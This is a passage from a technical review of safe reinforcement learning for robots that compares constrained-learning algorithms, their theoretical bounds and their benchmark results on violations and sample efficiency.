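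In a newer approach, described in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner first gathers data with policies that may be unsafe and then, with high probability, runs only safe ones. The total violation is at most the length of the first phase multiplied by the worst violation possible in an episode. A robot's first phase could take place in simulation, but the guarantee would carry over only if the simulator were accurate enough.

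When a safe policy is available, it doesn't have to be a very good one. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, use the known policy to search for one with more slack, then rely on that one. Their algorithm's regret grows with √K/ζ + 1/(mζ), and they prove that no algorithm that stays within the limit in every episode can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithms and factors such as the number of states. Suppose m is 0.1, ζ is 2 and K is a million. If we ignore those factors, the older bound of √K/m gives 10,000 and the new one gives 505. The small initial margin adds a fixed 5 to the new bound instead of slowing the whole of training.

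This result also suggests that safety throughout training need not require many more samples than strict safety at the end. Considering only the main term, the average regret falls to ε after about 1/(ε²ζ²) episodes, which is the same dependence on ε and ζ as in the strict bound. The main additional requirement is the known safe policy.

Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for robots that explore before anyone has specified a reward, but the claim of "nearly no additional" sample complexity in their paper's title is accurate only when the safest policy has plenty of slack. Their bound for safe exploration includes a factor of one over the square of that slack, measured on a scale where an episode's maximum cost is 1. With a slack of 0.1, this factor is 100.

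"Safe in every episode" is also weaker than it sounds, because the constraint applies only to the expected cost of each episode. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm chooses at random before each episode whether to run the known policy or an untested one. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, the cost budget is 3 and the known policy costs 1. In the first episode, the algorithm assumes that the untested policy could be unsafe at all 20 steps, for a cost of 20, so it runs that policy with a probability of about 10.5%. The expected cost is then at most 0.895 × 1 + 0.105 × 20, or about 3, which meets the constraint. But the untested policy takes random actions at this stage, so a person standing beside the robot would have about a one in ten chance of facing random movements.

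### What the bounds leave out

Most of these results assume a finite table of states, but a robot arm's joint angles are continuous. Dividing each of six angles into 10 intervals gives a million states, without counting joint speeds or the person's position. For an arm with 10 actions, 100 steps per episode and an allowed error of 10, the relaxed formula gives 100 billion episodes. Thumm and Althoff's arm reached a success rate of about 65% after roughly 6,000 episodes. Unlike a table, which treats each posture as unrelated, a neural network can apply what it learns in one posture to similar ones.

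Some theorists replace the table with a smaller set of features. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) studies relaxed and strict feasibility in environments with a linear structure. Huang and colleagues also have a version for environments with a small number of unknown features, where the bound depends on the fourth power of the number of features instead of on the number of states. However, the learner has to start with a set of candidate models that includes the true one, which is a demanding requirement when the environment contains a person.

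The guarantees also cover only expected cost, so they don't rule out single accidents. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* uses stricter limits that apply at each step. Its method requires only that some safe policy exists from the starting state, but it allows violations while the robot explores.

These are worst-case bounds, and typical tasks may be much easier. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested how well earlier bounds predict the performance of neural-network learners. They computed complete tables for 155 deterministic tasks, mostly video games, some with tens of millions of states. The bounds did not correlate well with whether the learners succeeded.

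In many of the tasks, the best action at each point was also the one that would give the highest return if all later actions were random. This much simpler property was more informative. It held in 80 of the 95 tasks that PPO solved within 5 million steps, but in only 24 of the 60 that it did not. None of the tasks had a safety limit, so the study doesn't test the factor of (H/ζ)² directly, but it is still a good reason not to use that factor to predict how long a particular robot will take to train.

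Benchmarks could test the factor by lowering the budget on a fixed task, which lowers ζ by the same amount. If ordinary tasks behave like the worst case, the number of steps needed to get close to the best safe return should rise steeply as ζ approaches zero.

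## Which constraint-based methods learn fastest, and how often do they break the limit?

No constraint-based method is fastest on every task. In CRAX, the largest comparison discussed here, a penalty method called P3O learned fastest on average but also exceeded the cost budget most during training. Two Lagrangian methods learned more slowly and ended within the budget more often. Results on individual tasks only weakly support the trade-off between speed and safety that this pattern suggests.

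### A price for unsafe behaviour

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by subtracting a penalty from the return:

L = J_r − λ × (J_c − d)

J_r is the policy's expected return per episode, J_c is its expected cost and d is the budget. The multiplier λ sets the size of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned weight on constraint violation. λ rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under.

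PPO-Lagrangian, the version that most benchmarks include, repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure the average cost.
2. Replace λ with λ + α × (cost − d), or with zero if the result is negative. The learning rate α sets how quickly the price changes.
3. Adjust the policy to make actions with a high value of A_r − λA_c more likely. A_r is how much more return an action leads to than the policy's average action, and A_c is how much more cost.

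In CRAX, λ starts at 0, α is 3, and the update uses cost per step instead of cost per episode. Suppose the budget is 25, episodes last 1,000 steps, and the first batch has an average cost of 60. The excess is 35 per episode, or 0.035 per step, so λ rises to 3 × 0.035 = 0.105. If the next batch averages 10, λ falls by 3 × 0.015 = 0.045, to 0.06.

A multiplier λ of 0.105 may be too low to change the robot's behaviour. An action that adds 2 to the return and 5 to the cost has a value of 2 − 0.105 × 5 = 1.475, so the algorithm still makes it more likely. The value becomes negative only when λ exceeds 0.4.

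### Why the cost overshoots

Each update adds the latest excess to the multiplier λ, so λ reflects the sum of all past excesses. Control engineers call this integral control. It reacts late because λ keeps rising as long as the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling quickly. λ peaks when the cost returns to the limit, and by then it is too high, so the policy becomes overcautious. Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern in training curves, where λ trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

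In a simple model of this effect, the policy's cost changes by 100 × (0.2 − λ) after each update but can't go below zero, so it rises when λ is below 0.2 and falls when λ is above 0.2. The first two rows of the table use the update rule above, starting from a cost of 60. The third row adds a term that responds directly to the current excess over the limit.

| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
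|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, integral control only | 60 | 70 | 66 | 50 | 26 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 31 | 50 |
| λ after the update | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Cost with the extra term | 60 | 35 | 32 | 30 | 28 | 27 | 26 | 26 | 25 | 25 |

With integral control only, the cost rises at first because the penalty is still too low, then falls to zero and rises again to twice the limit. Over the 14 updates, the cost exceeds the limit by a total of about 194, compared with 66 when the extra term is included.

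Raising α would make the multiplier respond faster but overshoot more. Lowering α doesn't solve the problem either. Stooke and colleagues point out that the method's convergence proofs assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so many unsafe policies may run before the penalty takes full effect.

### Damping the swings

Stooke and colleagues replaced the update with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative:

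λ = K_P × excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × change in excess

If the result is negative, λ is zero. The proportional term, which is the extra term in the table, raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it as soon as the cost falls. This term disappears once the cost is back at the budget, so the integral term has to supply the lasting part of λ. The derivative term responds to the trend in the cost and can raise λ before the cost reaches the budget, but it may make training unstable.

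In CRAX, K_P is 10 and the other two constants are 0.01. At a cost of 60, the proportional term immediately adds 10 × 0.035 = 0.35 to the penalty weight, more than three times the weight that PPO-Lagrangian sets after its first update. The integral term adds only 0.00035.

There is fairly good evidence that PID control reduces violations during training. On a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, Stooke and colleagues found that it damped swings in cost that otherwise continued throughout training. Ji and colleagues found that it reduced the time spent far over budget in Safety-Gymnasium. In CRAX, it led to less cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method exceeded the budget.

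However, the finished policies are not clearly safer. In Ji and colleagues' results for 20 navigation tasks, the PID method ended within the budget on 9 and PPO-Lagrangian on 14. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between a PID method and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a car drives to goals, both earned a return of 2.91, and their average costs were 13.7 and 16.7. In the worst 1% of episodes, the cost was at least 83 with PID control and 64 without it.

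PID control also adds three constants to tune, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* argues that good values rarely carry over from one task to another. It proposes a controller that estimates how much of the change in cost comes from disturbances, such as noise and shifts in the policy, and corrects for them. In its experiments, this made violations up to 74% less frequent and up to 89% smaller. But the method uses a temporary target that starts at the policy's current cost and gradually falls to the budget. If the first policy's cost is 60, the controller allows costs well above 25 for a while, which would be hard to accept on a robot that learns near people.

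A single Lagrange multiplier also gives the constraint the same weight in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses methods in which a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state. This can make the swings worse, because the network may set the multiplier too high for safe states near a hazard, or stop giving the right value for a dangerous state that the policy no longer visits. The proposed remedy adds a penalty that grows with the square of the amount over the limit. Stooke and colleagues note that such a penalty damps the swings much as their proportional term does.

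### Other ways to enforce the limit

At each update, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those that stay close to the current policy and have a predicted cost within the limit. If the current cost is 20 and the limit is 25, the update may raise the predicted cost by at most 5. CPO recalculates the penalty from scratch at each update, so past violations don't distort it. In theory, the amount by which a single update can exceed the limit is also bounded. In practice, CPO relies on approximations of how return and cost will change, and if these are wrong, a policy predicted to meet the limit may exceed it.

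FOCOPS addresses a similar problem with less computation. It first calculates the best action probabilities, whether or not a neural network can produce them, then trains the network to match them as closely as possible. This avoids CPO's heavy matrix calculations, although FOCOPS still needs a multiplier for the constraint.

In CRAX, P3O's penalty coefficient starts at 0.01, increases by 10% when the policy violates the constraint and decreases by 10% when it doesn't, so it takes 49 increases in a row to reach 1. At a constant cost of 60, PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier passes 1 on the tenth update. P3O's coefficient grows at the same rate whether the cost exceeds the limit by 1 or 1,000, whereas a Lagrangian multiplier grows faster when the excess is larger. The two penalties don't have exactly the same scale, but the slow start may help explain why P3O learns quickly and violates the constraint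 so much early in training.

CRPO uses no penalty term and instead chooses each step by checking the estimated cost. If the cost is within the limit, it takes a step to increase the return, and otherwise it takes a step to reduce the cost. A policy trained this way tends to end up just above or just below the limit.

These methods are usually on-policy, but SAC-Lagrangian is off-policy. It is based on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past steps and rewards the policy for varied actions. One set of networks learns from the stored steps to predict future return, and another to predict future cost. Training shifts the policy towards actions with a high predicted return minus λ times the predicted cost, and λ rises while the cost per episode exceeds the budget.

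Ray and colleagues suggested that off-policy methods could be safer during training because they store past data and can learn from the same accident many times. Without stored data, an agent has to keep having accidents to learn from them.

### Early comparisons

In 2019, Ray and colleagues reported that Lagrangian methods beat CPO on Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks, contrary to the original CPO paper. PPO-Lagrangian ended with 24% of unconstrained PPO's return and 2.6% of its excess cost, while CPO ended with 78% and 59%. CPO ranked lower under Safety Gym's rule because it ended over the cost limit, which Ray and colleagues attributed to errors in its approximations.

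The Lagrangian methods won partly because some robots did very little. On the tasks for the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's average return was zero. A Lagrangian version of TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, reached 5% of PPO's return. CPO reached 55%, but with slightly more excess cost than PPO. None of the three learned to walk safely. The results also came from only three runs per task, with settings tuned by hand.

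Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, found much the same pattern with more types of robot. They built seven safe methods on top of TRPO, set the budget to zero and trained each method twice per task. Their results for reaching goals among eight stationary hazards include two robot arms. Each entry gives the final return, then the final cost per episode.

| Robot | TRPO, no constraint | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
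|---|---|---|---|
| Point, a simple robot that moves in a plane | 26.2 / 7.5 | 25.5 / 2.5 | 25.9 / 3.2 |
| Arm with three joints | 19.9 / 23.9 | 6.1 / 2.1 | 16.3 / 22.1 |
| Arm with six joints | 4.4 / 15.0 | 1.2 / 6.9 | 4.4 / 13.0 |

On the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by two thirds and lost only 3% of the return. On both arms, it lost about 70% of the return, while CPO kept most of the return but barely reduced the cost. No method in the table reached the target of zero cost. The zero budget may have hurt the Lagrangian method, because the cost can never be below zero, so the multiplier can never fall. A few accidents early in training would then raise the penalty for the rest of the run.

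In Safety-Gymnasium, whether CPO or PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit more often depended on the type of task. On six tasks that reward running but impose a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98% and return by 45% compared with PPO. CPO earned almost the same average return as PPO-Lagrangian and met the cost limit on all six tasks, compared with five for PPO-Lagrangian. On the 20 navigation tasks, which have more random layouts, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on 14, CPO on 8 and FOCOPS on 7.

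### What CRAX found

Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe methods, with PPO as a reference, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. None of the tasks includes a person. In three of them, a simple rolling robot reaches goals, pushes a block or moves in a circle. A humanoid walks under a speed limit in one task and under a low ceiling in another. In the other three, a two-legged robot has to place its feet between hazards, a six-legged one has to keep certain feet off the floor, and a two-jointed arm has to reach a target without passing over hazardous patches.

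Every run lasted 500 million steps, and each method had ten training seeds per task. For each level, the table shows how many of the eight tasks a method was safe on, meaning its final cost was below 25. The last column counts its wins, which are tasks where it had the highest return among the safe methods, with the number at each level in brackets.

| Method | Safe at Level 1 | Safe at Level 2 | Safe at Level 3 | Share of all 24 tasks | Wins |
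|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7 | 8 | 8 | 96% | 2 (2, 0, 0) |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 7 | 7 | 83% | 6 (1, 2, 3) |
| PPO with PID control | 8 | 4 | 7 | 79% | 1 (0, 0, 1) |
| P3O | 5 | 6 | 6 | 71% | 8 (2, 3, 3) |
| CRPO | 6 | 5 | 3 | 58% | 3 (1, 2, 0) |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 7 | 3 | 2 | 50% | 1 (0, 0, 1) |
| PPO-Sauté | 3 | 2 | 1 | 25% | 1 (1, 0, 0) |
| PPO (ignores cost) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 12% | 2 (1, 1, 0) |

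PPO-Sauté, the method from *Saute RL*, gives the policy its remaining cost budget as an input. Its average cost was only 0.2 in that paper's car test, but it was safe on only a quarter of the tasks in CRAX.

P3O and FOCOPS won most often. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit most reliably, but it was often far too cautious. When the rolling robot had to reach goals at Level 2, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, less than half the limit, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6.

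The percentages exaggerate the differences in safety between the methods that adjust to the cost. PPO-Lagrangian, the PID method, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO failed the safety test 27 times, and in 20 of those cases, including seven of CRPO's ten, the final cost was less than 2 above the limit. The margin of error is often that large, even with ten seeds. When PPO and PPO-Sauté failed, they usually exceeded the limit by much more, with costs in the hundreds on some tasks.

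A method can rank first without learning the task. At the hardest level, the six-legged robot has to keep four of its feet off the floor. P3O ranked first there with a return of 0.1, because every other method that met the limit scored zero. PPO earned 15.6 on the same task by breaking the limit.

For the two-jointed arm, the closest of these robots to one on a work table, FOCOPS performed best as the hazards became denser. At Level 3, it earned a reward of 125 within the cost limit, compared with 48 for P3O, 43 for the PID method and 19 for PPO-Lagrangian. CRPO earned 140, but its cost was just over the limit.

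Tomilin and colleagues also computed reward efficiency and cumulative violation for four methods at Level 1. P3O had the highest average efficiency, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for the PID method. It learned faster than both on five of the eight tasks. It also had the highest cumulative violation on every task where any method exceeded the budget, except the one where the robot moves in a circle.

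P3O's violations were largest on the humanoid's speed-limit task, where its average excess over training was larger than the budget. PPO's final cost on this task was 1,153 per episode, so a method that reacts slowly has to cut its cost a lot to meet the budget. The two Lagrangian methods also went over budget during training, but all four methods were within it at the end. FOCOPS never went over budget, but it barely learned to walk, with a final return of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian.

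### Tighter and looser budgets

Changing the budget while keeping the method and task fixed tests how safety affects return more directly than comparing different methods does. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to each budget, and its return fell as the budget became stricter. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

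Theory predicts a lopsided result like this for the best possible policies. Suppose that before each episode a robot picks, with equal probability, either the best policy for a budget of 15 or the best policy for a budget of 35. Its expected cost is at most 25. The best return for a budget of 25 is therefore at least halfway between the other two, so tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lowers the best return by at least as much as loosening it to 35 raises it.

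This experiment shows that a stricter limit lowers the final return, at least for PPO-Lagrangian. It is weaker evidence about learning speed, because it compares returns at the end of training, not the number of steps each run took to get close to the best return for its own budget.

### Does learning faster mean breaking the limit more?

P3O's results are weak evidence that fast learning requires violations. Tomilin and colleagues compared only four methods on these scores, so even if speed and violations were unrelated, there would be a one in four chance that the fastest method also broke the limit most. The methods also differ in many ways besides how strictly they enforce the limit. FOCOPS, for example, doesn't use PPO's usual cap on the size of policy changes, and tightening that cap alone let the three PPO-based methods overtake FOCOPS on the block-pushing task.

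The pattern also does not hold on some individual tasks. FOCOPS was the most efficient method at reaching goals, pushing the block and moving the arm, but P3O had more cumulative violation on all three. On the circle task and the humanoid's speed-limit task, the PID method was both more efficient than PPO-Lagrangian and closer to the budget. On the block-pushing task, however, PPO-Lagrangian learned faster than the PID method and violated the constraint more.

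On two of the eight tasks, the low-ceiling task and the one where the two-legged robot steps between hazards, no method ever exceeded the limit, not even PPO. Safety therefore can't explain the differences in speed on these tasks in the usual way. If the constraint had no effect, PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier would stay at zero and the algorithm would be the same as PPO. But on the low-ceiling task, PPO earned 5,230 and PPO-Lagrangian only 2,793.

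Some of this gap may be chance, but the way CRAX applies the budget could also contribute. The methods use a limit per step, which is the budget divided by the full length of an episode. For the two-legged robot, this is 25/2,000 = 0.0125. If the robot falls after 100 steps with a total cost of 7, it is well within the budget for the episode, but its cost per step is 0.07, more than five times the limit. The penalty would then rise before the robot had learned to walk. CRPO would keep training the robot to reduce the cost instead of to do the task, which might be why it earned only 1,147 while PPO earned 8,262. If so, the constraint slowed learning because the limit used in training was stricter than the one used to judge safety.

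Safer methods did better than PPO on some other tasks. At Level 1 of the goal-reaching task, where the robot can pass through every hazard, FOCOPS and PPO earned similar returns of 37.2 and 36.6. Level 2 adds solid obstacles, and there FOCOPS earned 73.3 and P3O 64.1, both within the cost limit, while PPO earned 30.0 at a cost of 97.3. A lack of caution may partly explain PPO's low return, since a robot that hits a solid obstacle loses time finding a way around it. But it can't be the only reason, because PPO-Sauté earned 61.3 at an even higher cost of 126.9.

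### Reusing past data

Tomilin and colleagues compared SAC-Lagrangian with PPO-Lagrangian on four Level 1 tasks, training both for 500 million steps. SAC-Lagrangian kept the latest million steps in memory and used each step about 16 times on average. SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on all four tasks. It scored 4,988 on the low-ceiling task, while PPO-Lagrangian scored 2,719, and it was slightly ahead on the arm task.

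PPO-Lagrangian did better than SAC-Lagrangian on the goal-reaching task and on a speed-limit task with a four-legged robot. SAC-Lagrangian's costs on these tasks were 5.4 and 0.4, so it earned less return because it was more cautious than the limit required. Training was also slower with SAC, taking 41 minutes on the arm task compared with 13 for PPO. This difference hardly matters on a physical robot, where gathering experience takes much longer than computation.

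The comparison measures final return and cost, not reward efficiency or cumulative violation, so it doesn't show whether reusing data makes learning faster or reduces accidents during training. The runs were also more than 4,600 times as long as a three-hour session on a physical robot, which is 108,000 steps. Reusing data should help most when experience is scarce, so comparing the two methods after the first few hundred thousand steps would be a more useful test for a physical robot.

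## Can a learned model or a safe starting policy cut both samples and violations?

Off-policy methods such as SAC-Lagrangian get more out of each recorded step by reusing it. A learned model of the environment gets even more by predicting what would happen after actions the robot has never taken. The model, usually a neural network, learns from recorded steps to predict the next state, reward and cost. The policy can then train inside the model, without injuring anyone or using robot time.

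A learned model combined with a safe starting policy has let a small race car improve on hardware while staying within its limit on safety violations. However, reported sample counts usually leave out the data and simulation used to produce the starting policy.

### Practising inside a model

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which many later methods build on. MBPO starts from a state the robot has actually visited, uses the model to predict a few steps ahead, and trains the policy on a mixture of real and predicted steps. It needed fewer real steps than earlier model-based methods, and its final performance matched that of the best methods without a model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, there are often 5 to 20 predicted steps for every real one.

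The predictions have to be short because errors build up. Suppose each predicted step puts the robot's hand another 2 millimetres too far to the left. After 5 steps the error is 1 centimetre, but after 100 steps it is 20 centimetres, which could put the predicted hand on the wrong side of a person.

Training in a learned model also takes more computation. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) reports that MBPO achieves its sample efficiency with 2.5 to 5 times as many policy updates as SAC.

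### When the model is wrong about danger

A wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. Training makes this worse, because it steers the policy towards actions whose outcomes the model predicts too favourably. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot approaching an obstacle that it can no longer see. If its internal state no longer includes the obstacle's position, the model may predict a clear path, and the robot may not have time to stop when the obstacle reappears.

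A learned model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about dangerous states. A cautious robot rarely visits those states, so its model has the least data where errors matter most. Wang and colleagues add that a model can retain all the information needed to predict reward and still lose a detail that separates a safe action from an unsafe one.

The usual defence against model errors is to train several networks on the same data and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. If five networks predict that the arm will clear a person's hand by 9 to 11 centimetres, the estimate is probably reliable. If their predictions range from 2 to 20 centimetres, the robot should plan for 2 or less. This defence fails when all the networks make the same mistake. For example, if nobody in the recordings reaches across the table, all five may predict that nobody will. A shield that allows for every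 physically possible human movement doesn't depend on such recordings.

### How SOOPER decides who is in control

SOOPER, an algorithm that Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026, uses this kind of uncertainty to decide when a robot may try something new. It starts with a prior policy, which is cautious and often inefficient but should keep the cost within the budget. This policy can come from recorded data or from a simulator with randomly varied physics. A second policy starts as a copy of it and learns to do better.

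Before each action, SOOPER estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy for the rest of the episode. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic:

Q(s, a) = E[Σₖ γᵏ × (cₖ + κ × uₖ)]

Here cₖ is the predicted cost k steps from now, uₖ is the disagreement between the networks, and κ sets how heavily disagreement counts. γ is the discount factor. At step t, the learning policy may take its action only if

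(discounted cost so far) + γᵗ × Q(s, a) < d

Otherwise the prior policy acts.

Suppose the race car has a budget of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99. After 50 steps it has used up 2 units of cost, and the learning policy selects an action that would take it close to a tyre. The model predicts a further cost of 3, and disagreement between the networks adds 2.5, so Q is 5.5. The discount factor at step 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. The total is 2 + 0.605 × 5.5 = 5.3, which is over the budget, so the prior policy takes over and drives a longer route around the tyre.

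After more episodes, the networks agree better about driving near tyres, so the penalty for disagreement falls to 1 while the predicted cost stays the same. The same action now gives 2 + 0.605 × 4 = 4.4, and the car may try it.

Discounting loosens the rule late in a long episode. By step 300 the factor is about 0.05, so a predicted further cost of 20 adds only 1 to the total.

The learning policy trains on simulated episodes that end as soon as the rule would hand over control. Its reward for that last step is a low estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. If that estimate is 4, an episode that triggers a handover ends with a reward of 4, while a route that earns 7 without triggering one is worth 7. Training therefore favors routes that earn more and are safe enough to avoid a handover. The cost affects training only through these early endings, so an ordinary reinforcement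 learning algorithm can train the policy. SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree, and the data collected there later makes the rule less strict.

### What the guarantee assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode. Like the theorems for finite tables of states, the proof requires a known safe policy. The other main assumptions are:

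- random disturbances follow a normal distribution
- a small change in state or action causes only a small change in the next state, the reward and the cost, with known limits on how fast each can change
- the true behaviour of the environment always lies within the model's error bars
- the prior policy meets the budget in every environment that the initial knowledge allows

The experiments don't meet all of these conditions. In the Safety Gym tasks, for example, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, which breaks the second assumption. The disagreement between neural networks also isn't guaranteed to give correct error bars. When Wendl and colleagues departed from the theory by adding uniform noise of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, SOOPER still stayed within the budget on every task they tried.

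The proof also shows that regret, the total shortfall over N episodes, is at most proportional to √N times a factor that measures how much there is to learn about the environment. If that factor grows slowly enough with N, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

### What the SOOPER experiments measured

Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies for five simulated tasks under altered physics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, and then continued training under the true physics. They compared SOOPER with CRPO, with a Lagrangian-style method, and with SAILR, an earlier method that switches to a backup policy. All methods started from the same prior policy, with five training seeds each. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks, and on each task it did at least as well as any other method that also stayed within the budget. The costs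 are averages over 128 episodes, so single episodes may have exceeded the budget.

In another experiment, Wendl and colleagues made the goal in a Safety Gym task harder to find by halving its size. Policies that started from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes, even when the safe prior policy could take over. SOOPER learned it when its policy started as a copy of the prior policy. SAILR, which started from the same copy but intervened by braking, stayed within the budget but learned more slowly. The prior policy therefore served as both a backup and a starting point, and on this task the starting point seems to have mattered at least as much as the model.

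Ending the simulated episodes early also made handovers rarer as training went on. Without it, the learning policy got no signal that its actions were triggering handovers, and costs stayed high on the two tasks where the researchers tested this.

In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car acting 60 times a second had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost was the car's kinetic energy when it hit a tyre, plus 1 for every step outside the arena, so a hard crash added much more to the cost than a light touch. Starting from a policy trained in a physics simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the return, and the average cost over five seeds stayed within the budget throughout. Results were similar when the starting policy came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, roughly ten minutes of data.

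This is fairly strong evidence that a robot can learn on hardware without breaking its limit, at least on a short task with stationary obstacles, though a person would be much harder to model than a tyre.

### Checking a policy in several models at once

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (SBSRL), from May 2026, shares several authors with SOOPER. It draws a set of plausible models and requires the policy to meet the budget in every one, rather than adding a penalty for disagreement as SOOPER does. Suppose the budget is 15 and five models predict costs of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 17 for a new policy. A method that used only the average, 11.2, would run the policy, but SBSRL rejects it because one model predicts 17. The theoretical version also sets the limit slightly below the budget, in case none of the models is exactly right.

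SBSRL also replaces SOOPER's exploration bonus with a requirement that each episode pass through enough uncertain states to be informative. If the policy with the best predicted return already does that, the requirement changes nothing. Exploration stops once no safe policy can meet the requirement, because there is then little left to learn within the safe region.

The safety guarantee covers a version that uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives error bars with its predictions. It requires enough sampled models for at least one to be close to the truth. For a system with four state variables, a moderate bound of 2 on the error of the initial model (in the theory's units) and 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 8,900 models, but the experiments used 30. The neural-network version used five, and the paper describes it as a heuristic that the theorems do not cover.

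With 30 models, SBSRL had no violations on two simple balancing tasks over five seeds, while a version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both. The neural version of SBSRL learned on the same type of race car as SOOPER, with three seeds of 75 episodes each, starting from 25,000 real steps collected by a safe but mediocre policy. It achieved a higher return than its starting policy and kept the average cost within a budget of 15, which allows light contact with the tyres. The version that used only the average prediction had higher costs.

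SBSRL also achieved higher returns than SOOPER in five simulated tasks, and both stayed within the safety limit. MBPO, which has no extra caution built in, exceeded the limit on some of the tasks. Each result covers 25 runs, but these came from only five starting points, all trained on the same recorded data. They are therefore weaker evidence of how SBSRL performs with a poor dataset than 25 independent runs would be.

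### An arm that trains inside a video model

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses model-based training to teach a robot arm to move objects without touching an obstacle. The policy turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It is trained in a learned video model that predicts what the camera would see. One network estimates whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability of contact. Training applies a Lagrangian penalty to that probability.

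The table shows the results on physical arms, with ten trials on each of five tasks.

| Method | Task completed | Completed without touching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20% | 10% |
| SafeVLA (safety constraint, no world model) | 40% | 36% |
| WoVR (world model, no safety constraint) | 66% | 22% |
| *SafeDojo* (both) | 76% | 70% |

WoVR shows that training in a learned model can make a robot more capable without making it safe. Two thirds of the robot's successful trials involved contact with the obstacle.

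The advantage was smaller in simulation. *SafeDojo* completed 53% of episodes without contact, compared with 45% for SafeVLA, and both completed about 50% when the obstacles were in places that neither had trained on. The predicted cost was 0.10 at the end of training, half the limit of 0.20, but the arm still touched an obstacle in about 27% of test episodes on the training layouts. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the predicted cost is an average contact probability over the 16 riskiest steps, but a policy can be well within its limit in the model and still hit obstacles often.

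### Collecting fewer samples when the goals agree

A method can also save samples without a model or a safe starting policy. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presents ESPO, which changes how much data the robot collects for each policy update.

ESPO computes two gradients, the directions in which to change the policy to raise the return and to lower the cost. The gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, because a step along one then partly undoes a step along the other. When the cost is well below the limit, ESPO only raises the return, and when the cost is far above the limit, it only lowers the cost. When the cost is close to the limit, ESPO follows both gradients. If they conflict, it removes the part of each that opposes the other and collects more data for the next update. In all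 other cases, it collects less data.

On a reaching task, the standard batch was 16,000 steps. ESPO collected 17,600 after a conflict and 11,200 otherwise. Over 500 updates, it used 5.7 million steps, compared with 8 million each for CRPO and PCRPO. PCRPO balances the gradients in the same way as ESPO but has a fixed batch size. Across five tasks, ESPO used 22% to 36% fewer steps than the other methods. Gu and colleagues report, from at least three seeds, that it stayed within the cost limit and usually earned a higher return.

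However, the gradient rule may not explain much of the improvement. If every update on the reaching task had used the small batch, the total would have been 5.6 million steps. The actual total was 5.7 million, so only about 16 of the 500 updates could have used the large batch. A fairer comparison would be with PCRPO using 11,200 steps in every update, but the baselines all used 16,000.

On another task, in which a humanoid learns to stand up, ESPO had to ignore the return and optimize only for safety in 3 of its 500 updates, while CRPO did so in 322. Following both gradients therefore seems to reduce the back-and-forth between unsafe and overcautious policies.

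On three of the five tasks, ESPO left the safety cost out of its first 40 updates to encourage exploration. On the reaching task, 40 updates take at least 448,000 steps, more than four times as many as a three-hour session on a physical arm.

### Who pays for the prior?

The methods with the best safety records during training also had the most preparation, which their learning curves leave out.

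| Experiment | Preparation | Training on the task |
|---|---|---|
| SOOPER on the race car (Wendl and colleagues) | A policy trained in a physics simulator; in the second version, also 25,000 real steps | Real episodes, five seeds |
| SBSRL on the race car (*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*) | 25,000 real steps from a safe policy | 75 real episodes, three seeds |
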